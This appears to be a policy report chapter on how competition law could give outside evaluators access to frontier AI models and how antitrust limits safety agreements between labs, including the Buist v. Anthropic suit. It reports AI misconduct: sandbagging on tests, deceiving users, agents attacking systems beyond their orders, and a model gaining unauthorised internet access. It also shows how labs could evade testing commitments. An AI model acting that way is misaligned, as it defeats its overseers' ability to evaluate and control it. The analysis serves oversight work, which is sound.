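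The price would have to differ as well. Google collects search data anyway, so it loses little if it recovers only the cost of sharing it, but a lab builds a model to sell access to it. If training costs $1 billion and customers use 400 trillion tokens over the model's life, training adds $2.50 to the cost of each million tokens. If running the model costs $2 per million tokens, a price set at marginal cost would recover none of the $1 billion. Lower prices might make the race between labs less intense by reducing the potential profit, but they would also leave the lab less money to spend on safety.

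For a model like Mythos Preview, the safest order would give the excluded security company a narrow service instead of general access. The company could submit software it had permission to test, and the lab would run the model and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. This would remove most of the company's competitive disadvantage without giving it a general hacking tool. Reports on a few hundred programs would also be of limited use for training a rival model.

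## Getting outside safety evaluators in through a remedy

A safety evaluator that a lab shuts out of a powerful model usually can't complain of lost business, as a security company could, because evaluators don't compete with the lab or build products on the model. An authority would have to decide how deep the evaluator's access should go and then write that access into a remedy.

### Five depths of access

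| Depth | What the evaluator gets | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The app or programming interface that customers use | Whether the released product's safeguards hold |
| Use without safeguards | A version that also answers harmful requests | What an attacker who got past the safeguards could do |
| Reasoning and training records | The model's raw working, earlier versions and logs | Whether the model underperforms on purpose in tests, and whether training encouraged it |
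| Weights | A full copy of the model | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities |
| Presence among staff | A desk, internal tools and conversations | What the lab knows but hasn't written down |

Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 questions about growing a pathogen. An evaluator with ordinary access learns that the safeguards mostly work, but not whether the model could have answered the 98 questions it refused. That matters if someone steals the weights or finds a way around the safeguards. Testers of GPT-5's biological and cyber risks therefore used versions with and without safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Several organisations could also read the model's raw reasoning, the text it produces before answering, to check whether it was deliberately underperforming.

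*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) argues for going further, because an auditor who has the weights can mount stronger attacks and study the model's internal workings. But few outsiders have the computing power to do this with a frontier model. To estimate the worst an attacker could achieve with its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, and it asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the work. Extra copies of the weights also make theft easier.

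Evaluators can't request documents they don't know exist, so it helps to place them among the company's staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

### Why evaluators don't qualify under access orders

Authorities wrote the recent access orders to help competitors and set the eligibility conditions accordingly. Both search data orders are for companies that compete or plan to compete in search, and the WhatsApp order is for general-purpose assistants. A non-profit safety evaluator with 60 staff and no product does not qualify under any of them.

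The Android order comes closest to letting outside safety evaluators in, but its certifiers test assistants for hijacking rather than for catastrophic abilities. An evaluator could also register as a developer and use Google's on-device models, which the order opens to other services. But this would give it only ordinary use of models small enough to run on a phone, and the dangerous abilities are more likely to appear in the large models in Google's data centres.

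None of these orders gives a safety evaluator a right to examine a frontier model. Widening the definition of "competitor" to include evaluators would not be enough to create that right, because an evaluator needs to see the model's bad answers rather than the reliable supply of good ones that a competitor wants.

### Commitments in a merger case

An authority has the most freedom when a company offers commitments, because the company can promise more than the authority could demand. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in *Alrosa* (2010), a case about De Beers's promise to stop buying rough diamonds from a Russian competitor. *Alrosa* was an antitrust case, but a company that wants its merger cleared quickly has a similar reason to offer more than it has to.

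Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit is a useful precedent. To get clearance from the European Commission in 2020, Google promised to keep Fitbit users' health data out of its advertising for ten years. It also accepted a monitoring trustee with access to its records, staff, premises and technical information. A lab could offer outside safety evaluators much the same access.

It is hard to find a competition problem that outside safety testing would cure. The best candidate is a merger that removes a lab whose customers chose it for its safety. Published test results would help those customers compare the remaining suppliers, so the authority could defend requiring tests for hijacking and data leaks. It would struggle to defend tests for biological weapons on that basis, although the lab could offer them voluntarily. This approach also requires a deal that the authority can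 review, and most partnerships between labs and cloud companies have escaped review.

British ministers could deal with the first difficulty more openly. With Parliament's approval, they can add public-interest grounds to merger law, as they did for financial stability in 2008 and public health emergencies in 2020. An AI safety ground would let a minister accept a testing commitment explicitly for safety reasons, though still only from labs that merge.

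### Trustees and technical committees

The 2002 decree that settled the US government's case against Microsoft gave outsiders nearly the deepest level of access. It created a technical committee of three software experts. The government chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. Members couldn't have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year. Microsoft paid them and gave them offices, and they could interview employees and read Windows source code.

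Microsoft had to document how its software communicated with other programs. The committee's engineers proved useful by testing this documentation, in which they kept finding errors. The court extended parts of the decree, which expired in 2011. An authority that wants evaluators inside a lab for years can therefore cite Microsoft as a company that stayed in business under long-term technical oversight.

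However, the committee could report only to Microsoft, the authorities and the court, and nobody could use its findings as evidence in an enforcement case. It also checked only compliance with the decree. The technical committee in the US search case has a similar limit. Its members' expertise covers AI and data security, but they advise on carrying out a judgment about search, so they have no reason to examine whether Gemini could help with a cyberattack.

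European law adds another obstacle. In 2007 an EU court struck down part of the Commission's order against Microsoft because the order gave a trustee independent powers of investigation and made Microsoft pay for the trustee. A trustee with such powers therefore needs the company's agreement or a specific law. The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission appoint experts, but only to check compliance with that Act.

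The best legal opening for outside evaluators is probably a lab's own defence. If a dominant lab refuses to supply a competitor on the grounds that its model is too dangerous, someone has to check that claim, and a trustee could do so only by testing the model, probably with its safeguards removed. The lab could hardly call the test irrelevant after raising the issue itself. But this approach would cover only labs that restrict their models. A careless lab that sold the same abilities to everyone wouldn't need the defence, so its model wouldn't be tested this way.

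### Bans on silencing clauses

Some evaluators have access but can't freely publish what they learn. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing their work, and treated results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. An authority could argue that such clauses weaken competition on safety, because buyers can't compare products if each seller controls what testers publish. The rules on agreements apply even to companies that aren't dominant, so this argument is easier to use against a lab than a duty to supply.

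The closest precedents come from other areas of law. In a 2003 consumer protection case, a New York court barred the software company Network Associates from requiring customers to get its consent before publishing reviews or benchmark tests. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data.

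Labs also relax such terms under pressure. In May 2026 Anthropic let the organisations testing software with Claude Mythos Preview share their findings more widely, American Banker reported in *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Congressman Josh Gottheimer praised the change, arguing that a large company with access should be free to warn hospitals and utilities that run the same systems.

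A ban on silencing clauses wouldn't require a lab to invite outside evaluators, and a lab that lost control over publication might invite fewer of them. Some secrecy is also justified, since a report on how to extract a pathogen recipe from a model could help an attacker. An authority could therefore limit how long a lab may delay a report, instead of banning delay altogether.

### Equal terms for evaluators as customers

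Evaluators also buy access to models as ordinary customers, and a lab can close their accounts or restrict their use. A non-discrimination rule would stop a lab from dropping an evaluator for publishing an embarrassing result, or from giving it a specially prepared version of the model. In Europe, the legal basis would be the ban on a dominant company treating comparable customers differently, and in Britain it would be a conduct requirement on fair terms. The American judgment against Google imposes a similar duty in a commercial setting by requiring it to sell search results.

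Such a rule could sometimes reach the second depth. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security professionals more freedom to use its models for hacking-related work. An evaluator could argue that it is comparable to those professionals. It couldn't use the same argument to get weights or training records, because no customer gets them. European law would also require proof that the lab was dominant.

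### A sample commitment, and how to get round it

Suppose a cloud company wants to buy a frontier lab, and the authority worries that customers will lose a supplier known for its safety. To win clearance, the companies offer this commitment:

> For five years, the Lab will give two independent evaluators, approved by the Authority, access to each new frontier model at least 20 working days before release. Access will include a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. The evaluators may publish their findings once the Lab has had 10 working days to remove confidential information.

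The lab could obey every word and still make the tests nearly useless.

| Wording | What the lab could do | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Each new frontier model" | Call the next model an update | Cover any version that scores materially higher on agreed tests |
| "Before release" | Use the model internally for six months first | Start the clock at first internal use |
| "Access" | Allow 500 conversations a day | Match what the lab's own safety testers get |
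| "A version without safeguards" | Supply an early version and keep training | Repeat the tests if the model changes materially |
| "Confidential information" | Remove the evidence and leave the conclusions | List the permitted categories and let a trustee settle disputes |

The limit on conversations could do the most damage, though it looks harmless. If the model tries to deceive its user in one conversation out of 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 500 a day for 20 days, the evaluator gets 10,000, which leaves a 37% chance of seeing no attempt.

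Arguments about scope can also use up the time. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, began a pilot at OpenAI in November 2026. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four areas to examine: whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Within weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

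Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute suggests that a commitment should let the evaluators choose what to examine within a written list of topics. If the lab objects, it should have to keep the access open while a trustee decides, because a ten-day argument would use up half of a 20-day test.

Even the improved text doesn't cover what happens if the evaluators find something alarming. A competition authority generally couldn't stop the release on safety grounds, but it could make sure the finding reached customers and any public body that could act on it.

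### What the labs have agreed to voluntarily

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. The resulting arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
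| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact set categories but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | The same, and no results on internal-only models |

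METR is a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself decides whether material falls into a category it may redact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI has agreements with two more organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. The protocol in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to ask assessors to delay publication as well as to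 redact material.

The restrictions on conversations may matter more than those on documents. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

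Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the evaluator's access isn't comparable to an employee's, but the pilot's terms are still useful to someone drafting a remedy. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the unredacted report.

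### How much redaction costs

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic shows how much a lab can withhold even without a veto. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

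By contrast, redactions mattered little in a pilot earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions in the November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

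There is a reasonable case for this, because in the race models, helping the runner-up catch up often makes everyone less careful. But it leaves Parliament relying on METR's word, and METR has no legal power over Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough either, since it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also objects that Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time.

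A remedy could correct the last of these problems, because a lab that denied an evaluator access would break a binding promise and could face a fine. Competition authorities also have a standard way to handle secrets. In a "confidentiality ring", a few named outsiders, usually lawyers and economists, can read a company's documents if they agree not to share the contents, even with their own clients. A commitment could use the same method to let a public safety body read the evidence behind a redacted report.

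### Access by statute

The European Union already has rules that resemble the sample commitment. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. After release, they promise to give evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards.

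The code also protects testers who follow its rules in good faith. Signatories can't take legal action against them, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. The code's main weaknesses are that signing is voluntary, which let Meta decline, and that companies can dispute what "adequate" access means. The AI Act itself goes further, because the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it, and can demand access to the source code. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026, so in Europe a competition remedy would mostly duplicate them.

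The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study risks to society in the EU. National regulators, not the platforms, decide who qualifies, which is an attractive approach for AI. But the right covers a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as one of these platforms or search engines, and it gives access to data about a service, not to an unreleased model.

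In the United States, researchers have asked mainly for protection from the labs. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that labs promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts is at least as important, because a tester who sends a hundred questions about nerve agents looks much like an attacker. The paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for testers in advance. These protections help researchers test what ordinary users can already reach, but don't give them access to anything a lab keeps private.

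Congress is considering deeper access for evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, including the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. That bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a developer that refused testing could not release its model. The White House's AI task force has moved faster, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

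### Competition among evaluators

That deadline will create a rush of demand for auditors, and each lab will presumably choose its own. As with the vehicle inspection garages, more competition among auditors could make it easier for labs to find a lenient one.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a way to prevent this. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as legal, and the factories they audited then cut pollution. The experiment tested all these changes together,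 so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Measuring soot is also far easier than measuring whether an AI system would deceive its developer.

Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce do in these projects, removes only one of the pressures on evaluators. An evaluator that loses access has much less to publish, and donors may lose interest. With only about half a dozen labs at the frontier, offending two of them could shut it out of a third of the market. Money from a neutral source would help. If the labs had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $50 million a year, enough for 100 evaluators at $500,000 each. A competition authority couldn't impose such a levy without legislation.

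The competition authority could deal with other problems under its ordinary powers. If a lab hired the only strong team in some specialism on exclusive terms, it would deprive its competitors of good testing, and the authority could treat this like any other contract that ties up a scarce supplier. Buying the evaluator would have the same effect. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relays. A merger authority could ask whether other labs would lose a supplier they couldn't replace, and what would happen to the secrets the evaluator had learned from them.

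Britain's competition authority has already intervened in the market for financial auditors. It found that large companies rarely changed auditors, and since 2015 its order has required the biggest listed companies to put their audits out to tender at least every ten years. Regular tenders would suit AI testing less well if the lab picked the winner, because it could use each tender to replace a strict evaluator.

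### Should a competition authority run this?

Competition authorities are good at making companies keep detailed promises over many years, but they have little experience of judging whether a model is dangerous, and specialists aren't sure how to do it either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. A trustee can check whether a lab delivered 30,000 conversations, but it can't yet certify that the lab has its models under control. A commitment that required such a certificate would probably produce false reassurance.

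Competition authorities could hire experts or borrow them from a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests frontier models. The limits of their mandate are harder to overcome. EU courts can annul a decision if the Commission used a power for a purpose other than the one the law intended, and a testing programme with a weak competition rationale would be open to that challenge. A remedy also binds only the companies in the case, so it could subject a large, fairly careful lab to years of inspection while a smaller, more reckless one went untested. A statute covering every frontier developer would avoid that gap.

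A competition authority has the strongest case for acting when a lab buys up evaluators, ties them to exclusive contracts or silences them, because the authority can show harm to customers and competitors without proving that any model is dangerous. If a lab offers a testing commitment in a merger case, the authority should accept it only if a public safety body agrees to choose the evaluators and decide what they test. The authority would then only have to check whether the lab gave the evaluators access, and fine the lab if it didn't.

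## Checking safety agreements between rival labs

Competition law can also stop labs from cooperating. In the race models, an agreement to slow down could make every lab more careful. But American and European law treat an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as one of the most serious antitrust offences. A cautious lawyer may also advise a lab against milder cooperation that a court would allow. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development.

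### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a plaintiff has to prove that one exists. The court then judges the agreement by one of two methods.

Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them whatever their effects or the companies' reasons. The Justice Department can also prosecute them as crimes. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that output limits include agreements to restrict the development or availability of a product. An agreement not to train or release new models could therefore count as an output limit.

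The Supreme Court has occasionally examined the effects of an output limit instead of condemning it automatically. It did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned a cap on televised college football games, because a sports league can't exist without some common rules. The Court still struck down the cap. Labs would struggle to use this exception, because each can build a model without the others' agreement.

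Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. An agreement between three labs to build a shared test for hijacked assistants would probably pass, because buyers would learn more and the labs would still compete.

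Even under the rule of reason, safety is a difficult defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethics rule against competitive bidding, which barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better goods and services, and the Court thought that exempting dangerous products from the Act would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

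Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by test results, since the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But the engineers had a similar argument, because people who drive across a bridge didn't hire its designer. A lab would have to persuade the court that the scale of the danger makes a legal difference.

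The ruling still allows some safety arguments. Labs can defend an agreement to publish comparable test results because it helps buyers choose, which improves competition. But an agreement to slow down depends almost entirely on the claim that competition is itself the danger, which the ruling doesn't allow as a defense.

### The European exemption

Article 101(1) of the EU treaty expressly bans agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under this rule because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had used legitimate technical meetings to reach the agreement, and safety meetings between labs could lead to illegal agreements in the same way.

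Unlike the Sherman Act, the treaty has an exemption. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is lawful if the companies prove that:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit;
- it doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Its *Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) explain how it applies them. Standards are usually legally safe if anyone can take part in writing them, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt them and access to them is fair. Exchanging plans about future products is legally risky. A separate regulation automatically exempts joint research between competitors with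 a combined market share of up to 25%, unless they also agree to limit output.

The guidelines' chapter on sustainability also counts benefits to people outside the market, if the people who gain overlap substantially with the people who buy the product and the buyers' share of the gain makes up for what they lose. Suppose the leading labs agree to delay their next models by six months, which costs European users €5 billion in productivity and prevents an expected €10 billion of damage across the EU. If the damage would have fallen evenly on 450 million people, of whom 100 million use the models, the users' share of the benefit is €2.2 billion and the agreement fails this condition. If the delay prevented €30 billion of damage, their share would be €6.7 billion and the agreement would pass.

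Labs would find it very hard to prove such numbers, because experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The Commission has accepted such a calculation where the effects were easier to measure. In 1999 it exempted an agreement by most of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models, after finding that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. A pact to withdraw AI models that fail a safety test would resemble that agreement more than a general slowdown would.

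Britain has a similar exemption. For climate agreements, the CMA's *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) counts the benefits to all UK consumers, not just those who buy the product. The CMA could do the same for AI safety agreements, but the guidance doesn't cover them.

### Five kinds of conduct, from safest to riskiest

| Conduct | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lab pauses alone | Very low | There is no agreement |
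| Sharing threat information | Low | Technical warnings rarely affect competition |
| Joint testing | Low to moderate | Tests of unreleased models reveal rivals' plans |
| Common safety standards | Moderate | Members can use them to exclude competitors |
| An agreed pace of development | High | It limits output and innovation directly |

As OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Section 1 didn't prohibit the pause, because OpenAI could stop for its own reasons and restart without asking anyone. The pause began two days after the subscribers filed their lawsuit, so they might present it as part of the alleged agreement. OpenAI's records of the incident would be good evidence against that claim.

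The risk would have been greater if OpenAI had first asked Anthropic whether it would stop too. A lab can also create risk by attaching a condition to its announcement. Anthropic has written that it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same, and this statement can look like an offer. The FTC has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted them.

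Labs can share threat information with fairly little legal risk if they stick to technical facts, such as a new way round a model's safeguards or the pattern of a cyberattack. It is riskier for a lab to say "Our next model passed the danger threshold for biology last week", because that also reveals to competitors that a launch may be near. A neutral body can reduce the risk by removing names and dates before it passes on a warning. Each lab should then decide separately what to do. If labs agree to ban the same customer, that customer could sue them for a boycott.

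In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models in what they called a first-of-its-kind exercise. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased models. Commercial secrecy could equally explain it. An outside evaluator could test both companies' unreleased models and give each company only its own results and whatever both need to know to fix a shared weakness.

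Common safety standards are riskier because established companies have abused them before. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring filled a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipes, which they said were a fire hazard. The Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law. Even a standard written in good faith can keep competitors out. A testing programme that costs $30 million a year would take 0.3% of revenue at a lab that earns $10 billion and 15% at one that earns $200 million. This difference may be justified if both labs train equally dangerous models, but requiring the same tests for a small, weak model protects the large lab for little gain in safety.

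Agreeing on a pace of development carries by far the most legal risk, although how much depends on the agreement's design. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs then stop developing similar models until someone has found a way to reduce the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small. If each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is more defensible than a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products. A formal agreement between the labs could be illegal per se.

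A pause is more likely to last if the labs make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats. Those terms also give a plaintiff written proof of the agreement.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a lab can move from acting alone to making an agreement with a competitor. It promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But assisting the other project would presumably need that project's consent, and an agreement to help a competitor and withdraw from the market could break Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The clause's conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

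### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown grew out of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). Amodei called on labs to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and progress had therefore accelerated sharply since the summer. His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

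Amodei's plan had three steps, starting with embedded evaluators. Next, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the US government to mediate or at least enable the talks and to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026).

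Within a week, the essay had become the main evidence in a class action. The account of the complaint below comes mainly from *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) and *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| July | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow"; company representatives start meeting regularly |
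| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay; Musk replies "Dario is right"; OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also support it |
| 14 September | Altman says progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI won't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption |
| 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms that it has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks |
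| 18 September | Four subscribers file *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California |

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California who want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They make a single claim under Section 1. They argue that the labs broke the law by agreeing to slow down, and that this was an agreement to restrict both output and quality. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

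Unusually for a conspiracy case, the complaint contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the others accepted. They also argue that his call for a waiver proves the labs knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's decision not to wait proves they intended to go ahead anyway.

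This last argument could discourage companies from raising legal questions in public. American law lets companies lobby the government together, but a judge can still admit their requests as evidence of their intent. A lawyer who reads the complaint might advise other chief executives to say nothing about antitrust law.

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. The plaintiffs can also point to the private talks, which OpenAI has confirmed. But it is far from clear what the companies agreed to. On 12 September Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, which was to admit evaluators. The quoted statements don't set a speed limit, a maximum size for training runs or a release date. Executives can also share an opinion about how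 fast the industry should move without promising one another anything.

The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since it rests largely on Musk's short public reply. Lehane named only three companies as taking part in the talks, and the outcome for those three may depend on what their representatives discussed in the weeks before the essay. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand notes and messages from those meetings.

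Proving harm will be harder still. Plaintiffs in a price-fixing case can usually compare prices before and after the agreement. These subscribers say they pay the same price for a product that will improve more slowly than it should, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They concede in their complaint that the slowdown hasn't yet affected any product, because the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop.

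Damages could eventually become large. If an agreement delayed a better model by three months, and each of five million subscribers would have valued the improvement at $4 a month, the subscribers would together lose $60 million. Courts triple antitrust damages, so the companies would owe $180 million. But the plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement caused the delay, rather than a shortage of chips, a failed training run or a lab's own safety tests. Some subscribers might also have been better off with a model that had gone through three more months of testing.

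The plaintiffs' request for an injunction is more promising, since the law requires only a threat of harm, not a past loss. A judge could forbid the companies from discussing release dates or limits on training but leave each free to pause on its own. A precise order would do little damage to joint testing or the sharing of threat information, but a vague ban on "coordinating development" could deter labs from both.

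In another case, a judge in California recently dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. That case raised a different issue from *Buist*. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the users objected to Microsoft forcing OpenAI to use only its cloud. The *Buist* plaintiffs have an advantage because they allege an agreement between direct competitors, which courts treat more harshly than a contract between a company and its supplier.

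By 3 October, the four companies had received the complaint but hadn't responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December 2026. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, but the court would first have to decide whether they can represent other subscribers.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors without human help), and a controlled pace of development. He describes Anthropic's first steps towards these principles as "voluntary and unilateral", and a company would need to describe them that way to stay clear of Section 1.

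### Ways to make cooperation lawful

| Route | Threat sharing, testing and standards | Agreed pace | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Yes, for one proposal | Possible but unlikely | None |
| Agency guidance | Yes | Could explain when the rule of reason applies | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing; standards only in part | No | Lower damages |
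| Statutory exemption | If Congress includes them | If Congress includes it | Yes, if the text provides it |
| Binding government order | If the order requires them | Yes | Strong |

A business review letter is the quickest option for a specific plan. Companies describe the plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department approved a proposal by the Electric Power Research Institute to exchange information about cyber threats to power companies. Labs could seek a similar letter for sharing dangerous prompts. But a letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the *Buist* subscribers could have sued even if the labs had obtained one.

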